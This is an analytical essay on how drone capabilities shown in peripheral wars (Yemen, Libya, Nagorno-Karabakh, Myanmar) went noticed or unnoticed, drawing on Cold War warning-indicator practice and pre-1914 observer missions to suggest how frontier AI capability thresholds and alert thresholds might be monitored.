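# Capability Demonstrations in Peripheral Wars and the Design of AI Warning Indicators

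## Capability demonstrations, peripheral wars and warning indicators

In March 2017 *Iranian Technology Transfers to Yemen*, a report by Conflict Armament Research, a London organisation that traces weapons in war zones, described how the Houthis were crashing small drones into the radars of Patriot missile-defence batteries. The Houthis are a Yemeni armed movement, and the batteries belonged to the Saudi-led coalition they were fighting. On 14 September 2019 drones and missiles hit two oil sites in Saudi Arabia, Abqaiq and Khurais. The strike stopped about 5.7 million barrels a day of production in a country that had pumped 9.9 million a day in August, according to *Statement of Linda Capuano* (2019), the Senate testimony of the head of the US Energy Information Administration. The Houthis may well have had no part in it. Crisis Group relates that a UN panel judged them unlikely to be responsible,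 given the estimated range of the weapons. But cheap drones had already reached a well-defended target in Yemen, and the governments with the most to lose had two and a half years to consider the threat before the 2019 strike.

Wars that few outsiders were studying have often revealed what a weapon could do some time before it mattered elsewhere. People who worry about dangerous AI systems would like to use that time better than governments usually have with weapons.

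### Demonstrations, transfer and lead time

A *capability demonstration* is a real use or test that shows what a weapon or an AI system can do. It counts whether or not anyone draws a conclusion from it, so the attacks on the Patriot radars were a demonstration before any investigator wrote about them. A *peripheral conflict* is a war that draws little attention from the analysts and governments that could learn from it about their own security, however important it is to the people in it.

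*Transfer* is whether a result seen in one setting will hold in another, for example against a stronger opponent. Judging this is usually the hard part of interpreting a demonstration. *UAVs* (2026), a dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, compares two operations from 2025 that used similar small drones. Ukraine sent them against Russian bombers because its own aircraft could not reach targets so deep inside Russia. A few weeks later, Israel used them to suppress Iranian air defences so that its aircraft could get through. An observer who had seen only the Ukrainian operation might have concluded that small drones replace an air force, while one who had seen only the Israeli operation might have concluded that they help an air force get past enemy defences.

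*Lead time* is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and the moment it matters to those being warned. Its length depends on which start date is used. In October 2016 Conflict Armament Research examined a drone engine that soldiers from the United Arab Emirates had picked up after an attack in Yemen's Marib governorate. If the end point is the September 2019 attack on Abqaiq, the lead time was at least 35 months, but anyone who relied on the published report had only 30, because fieldwork and writing took the other five.

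Two kinds of drone recur in these wars. The first is the *armed drone*, a remotely flown aircraft that fires weapons and returns, such as the Turkish TB2 or the American Reaper. Its operators expect to reuse it, so each one shot down by air defences is a substantial loss.

A *one-way attack drone* destroys itself on its target. Drone Wars' *Small drones, big problem* explains that the warhead is part of the airframe. The Qasef-1 that the Houthis flew at the Patriot radars was a one-way attack drone. Analysts call such a drone a *loitering munition* if it circles while looking for a target, but writers often use the two terms interchangeably, and evidence about one kind is then mistaken for evidence about the other.

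### Where warning indicators come from

After the communist coup in Prague in February 1948, British and American analysts wanted to know whether the Red Army would move on Berlin next. The British had drawn up a checklist of signs for judging Soviet intentions in East Germany and shared it with Washington. American officials then seem to have produced a much longer list of 112 signs, which London's Joint Intelligence Committee cut to 81, according to *The Origins of Indications Intelligence*, a history of the practice in the United States, Britain and Canada.

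The early lists did not do much good. By 1949 at least two American groups were compiling signs of Soviet and Chinese plans, and by the spring of 1950 both were gravely concerned that an attack was coming somewhere. Cynthia Grabo recalls in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972) that their reports had a small circulation and probably never reached a policymaker. Grabo, an American intelligence analyst, spent three decades on warning problems and wrote the handbook, then classified, to train others. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and within weeks the informal effort became a formal committee of senior intelligence officers, soon known as the Watch Committee, which met weekly to assess whether an attack was on the way. From 1954 it had a full-time staff, the National Indications Center.

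Thomas Patton set out the method in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, published in 1959 in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. He defined an indicator as a "major action which the Soviets must take before they are ready for ...", and an indication as evidence that they are taking it or have taken it. Grabo's definition is looser because it includes steps that an enemy "should or may" take. More generally, an *indicator* is a possible sign of coming danger that is defined in advance, and an *indication* is an actual observation that matches it. Defining the indicator in advance matters most, because a watcher who decides what counts as a bad sign only after seeing it can always find an innocent explanation.

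One of Patton's examples shows how an indicator list works. Suppose analysts reason that a government about to risk nuclear war would first prepare to shelter its people, so they put late-stage civil defence preparations on the list. Staff at the American embassy in Moscow can't read the Soviet civil defence plan, so the analysts choose two signs that staff could see from the street on an ordinary day: closed subway stations and fire engines missing from their usual places. A closed station is only a weak indication, because stations also close for repairs. If the fire engines are missing too, the analysts become more suspicious and tell their collectors which other items on the list they now expect to see.

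Patton wanted the government to get warnings early and in stages. The first might express only unease. A later one would warn that war might be imminent if certain further things happened, and the last would express a conviction that an attack was coming.

Many warning signs fit more than one explanation. In Grabo's example, a government issues new cards to its military reservists. It may be about to call them up for war or for routine training, or an office may simply have changed its paperwork. The National Indications Center tried to measure this problem. In *A Study in Indications Methodology*, Ramsey and Boerner took 28 of the 123 indicators then on the Center's list and asked five people experienced in warning work to score each one against seven possible explanations, which ranged from a planned surprise attack to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. A score of +2 meant that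 the sign strongly supported the explanation, 0 that it made no difference, and −2 that it counted strongly against it.

On this scheme, a sign is useful when its scores differ between explanations. In a small illustration with three signs and three explanations, the third sign scores 1.5 under both the second and third explanations, so seeing it doesn't help an analyst choose between those two, however alarming it looks. When Ramsey and Boerner averaged the judges' scores for eight of the real indicators, limited war and guerrilla war had almost identical scores, while a planned surprise attack had a distinct pattern. The scores deserve little weight because they were five people's opinions about eight signs, with no actual attack to check them against. The judges' arguments over the scores were probably more useful. Some disagreements arose because judges had understood the seven explanations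 differently, and these shrank once everyone used the same definitions.

Grabo had modest expectations of indicator lists. She wrote that even a great crisis may involve only a small fraction of the items on a full list, and that collectors will see only a fraction of those. Merely ticking off items had never produced a warning, and in her view never would. She also reported that analysts had largely given up Patton's idea of sorting indicators by how long before an attack they should appear. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), the unclassified condensation of the handbook, cites as evidence the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968. Some of the units involved had deployed to the border in early May and waited more than three months. Before the suppression of the Hungarian revolt in 1956, by contrast, the whole sequence took a few days.

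As a side effect of that change, analysts dropped some long-term preparations from the lists, because a programme to build submarines, for example, reveals little about whether a war will start next month. The lists became a tool for detecting a known enemy's decision to go to war. A capability demonstration in a peripheral war, whether of drones or AI, resembles the long-term preparations they dropped, because it shows what has become possible, often before anyone has decided to use the capability against the people who need the warning.

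### What AI developers want warning of

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Their developers do not fully know in advance what a new model will be able to do, because its abilities come from training on very large amounts of data rather than being programmed individually. They find out through structured tests called *evaluations*, which might measure whether a model can break into a computer network without help or whether its answers would let a novice carry out dangerous laboratory work. Each result is a capability demonstration in the sense used above.

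A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or a government has said it will act. It may strengthen security around the model, tighten limits on who can use it, or delay its release. A threshold relates to an evaluation much as an indicator relates to an indication, and *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) already uses these Cold War terms to track the risk of people losing control of an AI system.

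Learning that a model has crossed a capability threshold on the day it crosses is too late for most purposes, because safeguards take time to build and test. Evaluations happen at intervals, and a model may do better once outsiders have worked out how to get more from it. The developer of an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download and run, cannot take back a release. Anyone monitoring carefully therefore sets an *alert threshold*, the strength of evidence at which to raise the alarm, below the capability threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not established that it had.

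Early alarms also have drawbacks. A developer that restricts a harmless model loses customers and time, and fewer people listen to an observer who raises the alarm too often.

A Soviet attack required a decision by the country's leaders, and Cold War analysts looked for signs of that decision. The comparison with AI is loose because a model can cross a capability threshold without anyone deciding that it should, and the company that trained it may be among the last to notice.

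### From demonstration to response

Before a demonstration can help anyone outside the war, someone has to notice it and record which weapon was used, against which target, with what result, and according to whom, in enough detail for others to check. Someone then has to judge whether the result will transfer to the setting they care about, and someone with the authority to act has to do so.

Grabo's account of the Chinese intervention in Korea in 1950 describes a warning that was issued but not acted on. American and allied forces advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border first detected Chinese troops in Korea around 26 October, took prisoners and identified units. Intelligence staffs recorded a large build-up across the border in Manchuria, though they underestimated its size. On 15 November the interagency committee in Washington reached a judgement that, in Grabo's view,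 gave substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention, though it could have been clearer. Nobody ordered the advance to stop or prepared defences, and the Chinese launched their main offensive on 26 November. Grabo concluded from such cases that a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and knows that it is a warning, and that the whole effort has failed if necessary action does not follow.

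A claim that the world "overlooked" a new weapon can refer to a failure at any of the four steps, and the remedies have little in common. Sending more observers to a war does not help a ministry that has filed away a good report without using it, and better reporting does little if readers believe that the losing side was simply incompetent.

Inaction is not always a failure. An analyst may notice a demonstration, record it well and correctly conclude that the capability would not work against a stronger opponent. Some scholars think this was the right response to much of the excitement about drones. To show that a step failed, one therefore has to show both that nobody acted and that acting would have made sense given what people could have known then.

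The recent drone wars each show mainly one failure. In Libya the failure was in recording what happened, in Nagorno-Karabakh in judging whether the lessons would transfer to other wars, and in Yemen in responding to a threat that investigators had already documented. Noticing, the first step, depends on which wars analysts choose to watch.

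## Why some wars are studied and others are not

Before 1914 the US Army had two chances to study what machine guns, trenches and massed artillery did to attacking infantry. The first was the war between Russia and Japan in Manchuria in 1904 and 1905. The second was the Balkan Wars, described in Boeckh and Rutar's *The Wars of Yesterday*. Serbia, Montenegro, Greece and Bulgaria declared war on the Ottoman Empire in October 1912, and Bulgaria fought its former allies in the summer of 1913. American officers argued about the Manchurian war for more than ten years but barely discussed the Balkan ones. Because the conflicts were similar and less than a decade apart, comparing the same army's responses to them comes close to an experiment in what makes an institution notice a war.

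### One army and two wars

Brian McAllister Linn, a historian of the US Army, made the comparison in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. When war broke out in 1904, the army sent officers to observe both sides, including John J. Pershing, who later commanded the American forces in France. *Bring back battlefield observers* (Griffiths, 2023) reports twelve officers with the Japanese armies alone, five of whom saw combat, but Yang's review of a book on such missions gives eight for both sides together. Linn ranks the American contingents among the largest.

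The War Department printed their reports in 1907 and distributed them to the army's schools. They filled five volumes and 1,800 pages, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. The *Journal of the Military Service Institution*, then the army's main forum for ideas, had begun publishing analyses within months of the war's outbreak. Officers from different branches argued about whether infantry could still assault a defended position, how to use artillery and whether cavalry had a future. Even officers at remote posts could read the evidence and send in articles.

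The army sent Lieutenant Sherman Miles to report on the Balkan Wars, in which perhaps 1.5 million men fought. Linn calls his reports clear, accurate and prescient. Miles described the terrible losses suffered in attacks on entrenched troops and the need for infantry and artillery to work together. He also stressed indirect fire, in which gunners shoot from behind cover at targets they cannot see. The War Department never published any of his reports.

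Linn went through the professional journals to see what officers could read instead. Only the *Journal of the Military Service Institution* covered the wars in any detail. A brigadier general from the supply branch wrote most of its coverage, working from newspapers and foreign periodicals, and in total the wars got barely as much space as a series on the customs of the late nineteenth-century army. Until 1915, the *Infantry Journal* offered a five-page synopsis, a short translation from German and a handful of editorials. That year it ran an artillery officer's essay on the siege of Adrianople. The *Field Artillery Journal* printed one lecture by a junior lieutenant in 1915, and the cavalry's journal gave the wars a few sentences.

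The army did get one more witness, by accident. Major Clyde Ford, an army doctor, had landed at Trieste on sick leave in July 1912 and stayed in contact with events in the region for eighteen months. *The Balkan Wars* (Ford, 1915) collects the lectures he then gave at the army's schools at Fort Leavenworth. He opened by apologising, as a non-combatant, for presuming to address fighting officers on the subject. By the time the lectures were published, Europe had been at war for months.

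Linn gives four reasons for the neglect. The army was absorbed in a border crisis with Mexico, and from August 1914 the war in Europe filled the journals. The army's leaders put little effort into the subject and produced no official history or summary of lessons. Many editors used the wars to confirm what they already believed. The *Infantry Journal*, which had long campaigned about American unpreparedness, admired how fast the Bulgarians had mobilised, and the cavalry's journal found proof that cavalry mattered. Finally, nobody writing about the Balkans identified a lesson that the army needed to apply at once. After the Japanese siege of Port Arthur, by contrast, American officers took barely a year to conclude that the navy could not defend the base it was planning at Subic Bay in the Philippines.

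These reasons are not equally strong. Officers also read the Manchurian war for confirmation, so that habit cannot explain the difference in attention. Saying that the leadership made little effort nearly restates the fact to be explained. The Mexican crisis and the lack of an immediate use do distinguish the two cases, and they are much the same reason, because the army had an urgent problem elsewhere that events in Thrace and Macedonia did nothing to solve.

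Restricted access does not fully explain the neglect of the Balkan Wars. *The lessons of the Balkan Wars*, a page on the enthusiast site bulgarianartillery.it, reports that the German minister in Sofia complained in February 1913 that Bulgaria had not let military attachés or correspondents follow operations. But the Japanese also kept foreigners waiting in 1904, and Miles saw enough to write good reports despite Bulgaria's restrictions. Those restrictions can't explain why officials in Washington left his reports in a file.

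Timing is a more serious complication. The Manchurian war ended nine years before the European one began, and the Balkan Wars ended only a year before it. An officer who wanted to know about trenches in 1915 could reasonably turn to France, where the evidence was fresher and far more plentiful, so some of the neglect that Linn measured probably mattered little. The harmful neglect came before August 1914, when Miles's reports were among the best evidence available.

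### Close study, poor results

The British paid more attention to the Manchurian war than the Americans did. The historian Philip Towle writes in *Aspects of the Russo-Japanese War* (1998) that Britain's armed forces had never made a greater effort to learn from a foreign campaign. They produced three official histories, and the army's sold 10,000 copies. Much of the interest again came from the war's immediate relevance. Britain had an alliance with Japan and might have had to join the war if France came in on Russia's side. The army had also just struggled to beat Boer farmers in South Africa, and it wanted to know what it was doing wrong.

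British observers of the Russo-Japanese War reported that infantry on both sides had begun advancing in looser formations to survive the fire. Conservative officers at home preferred to believe that Japan had won through courage and wide turning movements. Towle finds that their view gradually prevailed, so British tactics became more old-fashioned as the war receded. Most of the observers themselves blamed the failure of cavalry on poor horsemen or unsuitable ground, and did not conclude that the machine gun had made the cavalry charge obsolete.

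General Sir Montagu Gerard, who was with the Russians, understood better than many of his colleagues where warfare was heading. He died during the campaign, and the War Office never printed his reports. Towle doubts that readers in London would have accepted them, because they would have threatened the branches with the most to lose. Publishing could have helped with Miles's reports, which busy people may have ignored out of indifference, but it could not have overcome the active resistance that Gerard's would have met.

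In a 2006 chapter that a Modern War Institute article revisits, Jonathan Bailey, a retired British general and historian, made the harshest case against the armies of the time. He argued that observers had identified practically every tactical lesson of 1904–05 and that their armies often ignored them. His main example is indirect fire. Younger British gunners pressed for it after Manchuria, but senior officers, some of whom thought it less honourable, overruled them. Colonel John Headlam, who played a key part in blocking it, was a brigadier general by the time he fought at Le Cateau on 26 August 1914. He placed his guns in the open there, 50 to 200 metres from the infantry's front line, and when two battery commanders moved theirs behind cover, he ordered them back. The British lost the battle after eight hours of bombardment. Headlam later wrote the official history of the artillery for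 those years, which states that indirect fire had been impractical before 1914.

Headlam was also among the officers who quickly modernised British gunnery in 1915, which suggests that he could learn when his own men were being killed. Another difficulty for Bailey's argument is that Japan had won the war largely by attacking, so an officer who concluded that determined attacks still worked was not simply ignoring the facts. Bailey replies that the attacks succeeded only where Russian morale collapsed, but that was hard for an observer in Manchuria to establish. The historian Michael Howard attributed the worst losses of the First World War more to inexperience and the difficulty of coordinating fire and movement on that scale than to bad doctrine. RealClearHistory's *Japan's Opening Volley* (2018) goes further and calls it laughable to suppose that the generals of 1914 had missed the lessons,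 since every great power had sent observers and its staff had studied their reports in detail.

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the armies noticed the fighting in Manchuria, but they disagree over whether a sensible reader in 1910 should have concluded that frontal attacks were hopeless. The US Army gained a more modest benefit from its close study of the war. Linn thinks the long argument gave officers shared knowledge of the problems they would meet in France, even though it settled nothing.

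### Choosing the observers

What an army notices in a foreign war also depends on whom it sends and what it asks them to find. Brent Sterling's *Other People's Wars* (2021) studies American attempts to learn from four foreign wars: the Crimean War, the Russo-Japanese War, the Spanish Civil War and the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Sterling, a defence analyst, distinguishes drawing a lesson, which an observer can do alone, from learning one, which requires the organisation to change its behaviour.

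In 1855 Jefferson Davis, then secretary of war, sent three able officers to the Crimea with a two-page letter of instructions covering supply, troop transport, sieges, coastal defences and camels, as Griffiths (2023) relates in *U.S. Military Observers And Why They Are Needed In Ukraine*. Diplomatic obstacles delayed the officers, who arrived just as the siege of Sevastopol ended. They published three separate, narrow volumes, the last of them seven months into the American Civil War. Davis and some army leaders nonetheless used the war to argue for more masonry forts. According to Yang's summary of Sterling, they credited Russian walls with repelling the allies and paid too little attention to the allies' poorly coordinated assault.

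In 1904, Japan would not let US Navy officers near the waters off Port Arthur, so the navy relied on Japanese liaison officers and on foreign attachés who had seen the fighting. The navy concluded that the war had confirmed its existing belief that victory at sea comes from concentrating the largest warships.

Britain chose some of its senior observers for reasons that had little to do with the task. Towle notes that Sir William Nicholson and Sir Ian Hamilton were available because a reform had just removed them from their posts at the War Office. Younger officers already in Japan to learn the language resented them, and the two generals could not stand each other. Hamilton had commanded the School of Musketry, and Modern War Institute's *Learning the Wrong Lessons* quotes Towle's verdict that each observer's lessons tended to reinforce "his own belief and the interests of his regiment or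 corps". Sending more observers did not reliably help either. Sterling found that observers posted to different phases of a war often contradicted one another and buried the important findings under minor ones.

In the 1930s the American attaché in Spain, Colonel Stephen Fuqua, reported to the War Department every other week. His reports were detailed, but most were restricted, and nobody compiled them into a published volume. The Army Air Corps, which was committed to strategic bombing, ignored how German aircraft supported ground troops.

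The American mission to study the 1973 Arab-Israeli war was a success. Egyptian anti-tank missiles had destroyed about a hundred Israeli tanks on the first day, and over the 18-day war Egypt and Syria lost as many tanks as the United States kept in Europe. American observers got in only after the fighting stopped. But the secretary of defence had asked for the survey, the army gave the job to the command that wrote its doctrine, and Israel opened its battlefields and let the observers talk to its commanders. General Donn Starry, the army's main observer, went on to run that command. The findings helped shape AirLand Battle, the doctrine the army used in the Gulf War. Some of the advice conflicted, however. One set of observers wanted more combat vehicles and fewer support troops, another wanted the reverse, and the army spent several years trying both.

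Griffiths, a serving US Army officer, added the Franco-Prussian War and the years 1914–17 to Sterling's cases and scored the six missions on their team, instructions, access, timing and report. A prompt, widely distributed report was most closely associated with success. A capable team with clear orders from someone senior seemed necessary but not sufficient, and access to the battlefield mattered less than one might expect. The finding about reports is partly circular, because Griffiths counts a mission as successful if it provoked debate, and published reports are what people debate. By this definition, the 1904–05 mission succeeded, although he accepts that it brought no major change before 1917.

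Studies of observer missions also start from wars that somebody thought worth a mission. The Balkan case helps correct for this selection bias. Miles was a good observer and reported accurately, but no senior official had a question for him to answer. In 1973 the army was leaving Vietnam and deciding how to fight its next war, and its leaders badly wanted to know what the new missiles did to tanks.

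### Attention to recent wars

Griffiths wrote in 2023 that the United States had sent no significant observer mission since 1973. Defence attachés now rarely visit battlefields, and intelligence agencies concentrate on foreign leaders' decisions and nuclear weapons, giving low priority to how other people fight. What they do collect is usually classified, so many of the officers who write doctrine cannot see it. Connable, a Marine veteran who built a database of battles, told Air Force Times in 2025 that hardly anyone was examining battlefields first-hand in Syria, Iraq and the early war in Ukraine, the way researchers once had, so analysts based their assumptions on second- and third-hand accounts.

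Azerbaijan used armed drones and loitering munitions against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh for 44 days from late September 2020. Keating's *The overlooked conflict that altered the nature of war* attributes the war's thin international coverage to the Covid-19 pandemic, protests around the world and a bitter American presidential election. The parallel with Mexico in 1912 is close, though Keating gives no figures. The war was unusually easy to observe because both sides published large amounts of drone and phone footage. Some specialists drew conclusions while it was still going on, including the military analyst Michael Kofman, who warned that cheap drones were spreading faster than cost-effective defences. Most editors and officials, however, were occupied with other matters.

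Ukraine shows how much study a war can attract when it seems to bear on readers' own future. *The Ukraine Papers* (2025) reports that the Modern War Institute had published almost a hundred articles and podcasts on the war since 2022, or about one every two weeks. Because this count covers one outlet and one war, it can't show how much less the wars in Yemen, Libya and Karabakh were studied, and it doesn't measure the quality of the pieces. A fair comparison would count items on each war in the same journals over the same number of months, and would count first-hand studies separately from commentary. Linn did roughly this by hand for 1912, and his result is more informative than a raw total because he could say that the best-informed account never reached the journals.

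Heavy attention to one war can lead armies to neglect others. Linn fears that Ukraine and Gaza will become the template for modern warfare, as the Gulf War did for the US Army of the 1990s, while officers ignore other kinds of fighting, such as those in Myanmar and Mexico.

### Little-studied wars in 2025 and 2026

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021, and a national uprising followed. Arnold's *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (2026) ranks the war second by treating Russia and Ukraine as a single theatre. ACLED's *The war from the sky* (2025) counts them separately and ranks Myanmar third. By mid-2025 ACLED, which compiles records of political violence worldwide, had logged more than 2,100 drone strike events by resistance groups, at over 600 places, and more than 570 by the military. It records several strikes on one place in one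 day as a single event and classifies strikes made during ground battles as battles, so the true number of strikes is higher, perhaps much higher.

At first, the resistance's new armed groups lacked rifles and ammunition. Farmers already used Chinese crop-spraying drones, and fighters adapted these to drop small bombs on outposts they could not have attacked on foot. From late 2023, an alliance of better-armed ethnic groups used swarms of drones in an offensive that took dozens of towns in the north-east.

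The military then bought Chinese and Russian equipment, copied some of its opponents' designs and installed jammers at nearly all its major bases. The best jammers block four frequency channels at up to a kilometre, and most resistance drones can use only three. China also closed some border crossings, and the price of an agricultural drone suitable for combat roughly doubled in two years, to about $6,250. One small group in the Sagaing region lost seven drones to jamming and went back to fighting on the ground. The war in Myanmar provides a good deal of evidence about what happens to a force that takes an early lead with commercial drones and then loses its supplier, while the war in Ukraine provides little, because Ukraine has the support of other states and hundreds of manufacturers.

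The fighting continued into 2026. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* lists 55 drone strike events between 1 January and 25 February, 40 of them by the military. On 20 February a one-way attack drone damaged a passenger aircraft about to leave Myitkyina airport for Mandalay. Nobody claimed the attack. Stratsea's *Myanmar's Drone War* reports a theory that airport guards had shot down a drone aimed at the army headquarters next door.

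An observer who went to Myanmar only to study drones would also miss that the military has begun bombing villages from paramotors, which are crewed paragliders with engines. ACLED recorded two such incidents in 2024, 353 in 2025 and more than 100 in the first five months of 2026, according to figures The Guardian published in June 2026.

Specialists still study the war in Myanmar, which Arnold says people often dismiss as a "forgotten war". ACLED's study drew on 17 interviews with fighters, defectors, journalists and analysts, and in 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute published Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo's *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, which takes Myanmar as its case. Military planners elsewhere are in much the same position as American officers in 1913. They have good accounts available, but it is unclear whether anyone who controls a budget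 has a reason to read them.

Analysts who do mention Myanmar often treat its drone use as derived from Ukraine's. *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine's Drone War* (Peterson, 2026) states that tactics and technologies from that war have already appeared in Myanmar, Colombia and Mexico. Some surely have, but ACLED dates the Myanmar resistance's first reported drone attack to December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion, although Ukrainian volunteers had been arming commercial drones since 2014. Analysts who assume that new ideas come only from Ukraine have little reason to look for them elsewhere.

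Peterson gives no counts for the armed groups in Colombia or the cartels in Mexico. Sudan and the countries of the Sahel, the belt south of the Sahara where governments are fighting jihadist insurgents, all came below Myanmar in ACLED's 2025 ranking of recorded drone events. That ranking is weak evidence that drones matter less in those wars, because ACLED records only events that someone reports and can easily undercount drone use where there are few reporters.

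## How evidence from a remote war is recorded: Libya, 2019 to 2021

Outsiders noticed the drones in Libya. The UN envoy there, Ghassan Salamé, called the country "probably the biggest drone war theater in the world" (Lacher, 2020, *Drones, Deniability, and Disinformation*), and the UN mission kept an estimate of the number of strikes. The failure was that, although many people recorded what the drones did, hardly any of them had the job of finding out how well the weapons worked. The most famous item in the record attracted little attention for months, and then newspapers exaggerated its importance.

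### The battle for Tripoli

Khalifa Haftar, whose forces controlled eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli on 4 April 2019. The city was the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord, which a coalition of militias defended. The United Arab Emirates had supplied Haftar with Chinese-made Wing Loong II armed drones and probably operated them, according to *Turning the Tide* (Pack and Pusztai, 2020). Turkey backed the government with TB2 drones, which arrived about a month into the battle. On 18 May a cargo ship in Tripoli unloaded trucks of a model that Ukraine uses with its TB2s, as Binnie reported in *Turkish UAVs suffer high attrition in Libya*.

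The TB2s did badly at first. Haftar also had the Pantsir S-1, a Russian-made air-defence vehicle armed with missiles and guns, which the Emirates had supplied. Turkey delivered about 24 drones in 2019, and by September Haftar's side had destroyed nearly all of the first batch.

The balance changed after the government signed a military agreement with Turkey in November 2019. From January 2020 Turkey sent frigates, anti-aircraft missiles, more drones, officers to plan operations and the Koral jamming system. Haftar's air force largely stayed away from Tripoli after that. On 27 March the government announced an offensive. Koral operators located the Pantsirs' radars, then either jammed them while drones attacked or passed their positions to artillery almost 50 kilometres away. Haftar lost the al-Watiya air base on 18 May and had withdrawn from the outskirts of Tripoli by early June.

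### Which numbers are solid

On 18 November 2019 Salamé told the UN Security Council that the UN mission estimated "well above 800" drone strikes for Haftar's side since April and around 240 for the government. A year later Pack and Pusztai gave a total of 1,040 recorded strikes, 800 of them for Haftar. They probably added the UN's two estimates and dropped the words "well above", since 800 and 240 make exactly 1,040. A reader who found both sources might take the second as confirmation of the first.

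The order of magnitude is reasonably reliable, but the split between the two sides is less so, because at least five foreign states and two Libyan air forces could have dropped any given bomb. Lacher found that neither the UN mission nor Western governments would publicly say who was responsible. People with a reason to know worked it out from the debris, the precision of the hit, and whether witnesses had heard a drone or a jet.

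The claims about Pantsirs are easier to check. The government said it had put ten out of action between 16 and 20 May 2020, destroying nine and capturing one. T-Intelligence's *Lethal Stalkers* (2020), published two days later, repeats the figure of ten in its opening sentence, but the videos and photographs it examined support five, with four total losses and one damaged. The other claims may be true, since armies seldom release footage of every strike, but outsiders had no way to confirm them.

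The circumstances of those five matter more than the total. One Pantsir was on a trailer south of Sirte. Another was moving near the town of Tarhuna with its systems off. Two were inside aircraft shelters at al-Watiya, and one of those shelters collapsed so completely that T-Intelligence suspected a cruise missile from a Turkish frigate, or ammunition exploding inside. Only the fifth was scanning with its radar when the missile hit. The footage is good evidence that TB2s could find and hit Pantsirs whose crews were unprepared, but it contains just one clear case of a TB2 beating a Pantsir that was switched on. A defence ministry that had only the number ten would have drawn a much stronger conclusion about the TB2's ability to beat Pantsirs.

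The record of TB2 losses has similar gaps. Crino and Dreby, who run a consultancy that tests defences against small drones, tracked eight TB2 crash sites in April 2020 in *Drone Losses Impact Turkey's Fighting in Libya* (2020). They guessed that the eight were most of the TB2s Turkey then had in Libya. Pack and Pusztai put total deliveries at several dozen, so the guess is shaky, but eight is a sound minimum for losses that month. The cause of a loss, which anyone assessing the Pantsir needs to know, is often harder to establish than the loss itself. The Aviation Safety Network entry for a TB2 lost near Sirte in June 2020 rests on a video that Haftar's side released. The entry appears to count two aircraft, but the social media post it quotes mentions one, and the person who posted it did not know whether a Pantsir or a MiG-29 fighter had shot it down.

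Accounts of the drones' performance also depended on when they appeared. Crino and Dreby published on 10 May, when the government's advance had stalled, and named the loss of drone cover as a likely reason. Within ten days, the Pantsir videos were circulating as proof that the TB2 had triumphed. Both accounts were fair, but each covered only a few weeks of fighting.

### Two paragraphs in 548 pages

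The UN Security Council banned arms deliveries to Libya in 2011, and a panel of outside experts reports to it on violations. The panel's 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) describes in two paragraphs what happened to Haftar's troops as they fell back. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating units, and that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

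The Kargu-2 is a one-way attack drone with four rotors, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself by recognising objects in its camera's view.

Press accounts dated the attack to March 2020. The panel gave no date, writing only that the attacks came "subsequently" to the offensive, which it dated to 27 March in one place and 23 March in another. Haftar's forces were still retreating in early June, so the attack could have happened at any time over about ten weeks. The table uses 27 March as its starting date.

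| Step | Date | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Government announces its offensive | 27 March 2020 | – |
| Panel identifies the Kargu-2 in Libya | 27 May 2020 | 2 months |
| Panel sends its report to the sanctions committee | 18 February 2021 | almost 11 months |
| Date of the published report | 8 March 2021 | 11 months and 9 days |
| Press coverage begins | late May 2021 | 14 months |

If the attack took place in early June 2020, the report came out nine months after it and the newspaper stories came out just under a year after it.

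UN procedure caused little of this delay. The committee received, considered and released the report in less than three weeks. The longest wait was the almost nine months between when the panel identified the drone and when it submitted its final report, though the panel sent the committee 13 updates during its mandate, so some governments may have heard about the weapon sooner. The general press reported on the passage about eleven weeks after the report's release.

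The panel's previous report received attention more quickly. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Letter dated 29 November 2019 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2019) took six weeks to pass through the committee and became public on 11 December. By the next day Binnie, who covers defence for the trade publisher Janes, had written up its findings on TB2 losses. A specialist was waiting for news about a well-known aircraft, whereas apparently nobody was reading the 2021 report for news about autonomous weapons.

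In an article first posted on LinkedIn ten months before the panel's report, Crino and Dreby listed one-way attack drones, which both sides used, among the lessons of the April fighting.

### What the passage establishes

The panel's report is good evidence that Turkey had sent the Kargu-2 to Libya, fair evidence that the government's side used it, and weak evidence for anything more. Because the key sentence uses "or", it would still be true if TB2s had carried out every attack. The panel wrote that the weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link, but did not state that any had flown in that mode. Even a weapon attacking without a data link may not have chosen its own target, since a person could pick the target before the link drops.

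The panel did not report that the drone killed anyone. The phrase "significant casualties" in the second paragraph refers to Pantsir systems, but James Vincent applied it to Haftar's troops in one of the more careful articles, published in The Verge on 3 June 2021. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, in the Red Cross casebook on the laws of war, includes both the article and the original paragraphs.

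There is also some doubt about which weapon the panel meant. It referred to "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in the plural and credited them, along with armed drones, with defeating the Pantsirs. The panel had also identified the Harpy, a loitering munition, on the government's side in Libya. Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s to home in on the radar emissions of air defences, and its manufacturer calls it autonomous. It is a much more likely weapon against a Pantsir's radar than a small drone with an explosive charge meant for people. If the panel meant the Harpy, part of the passage describes a technology several decades old.

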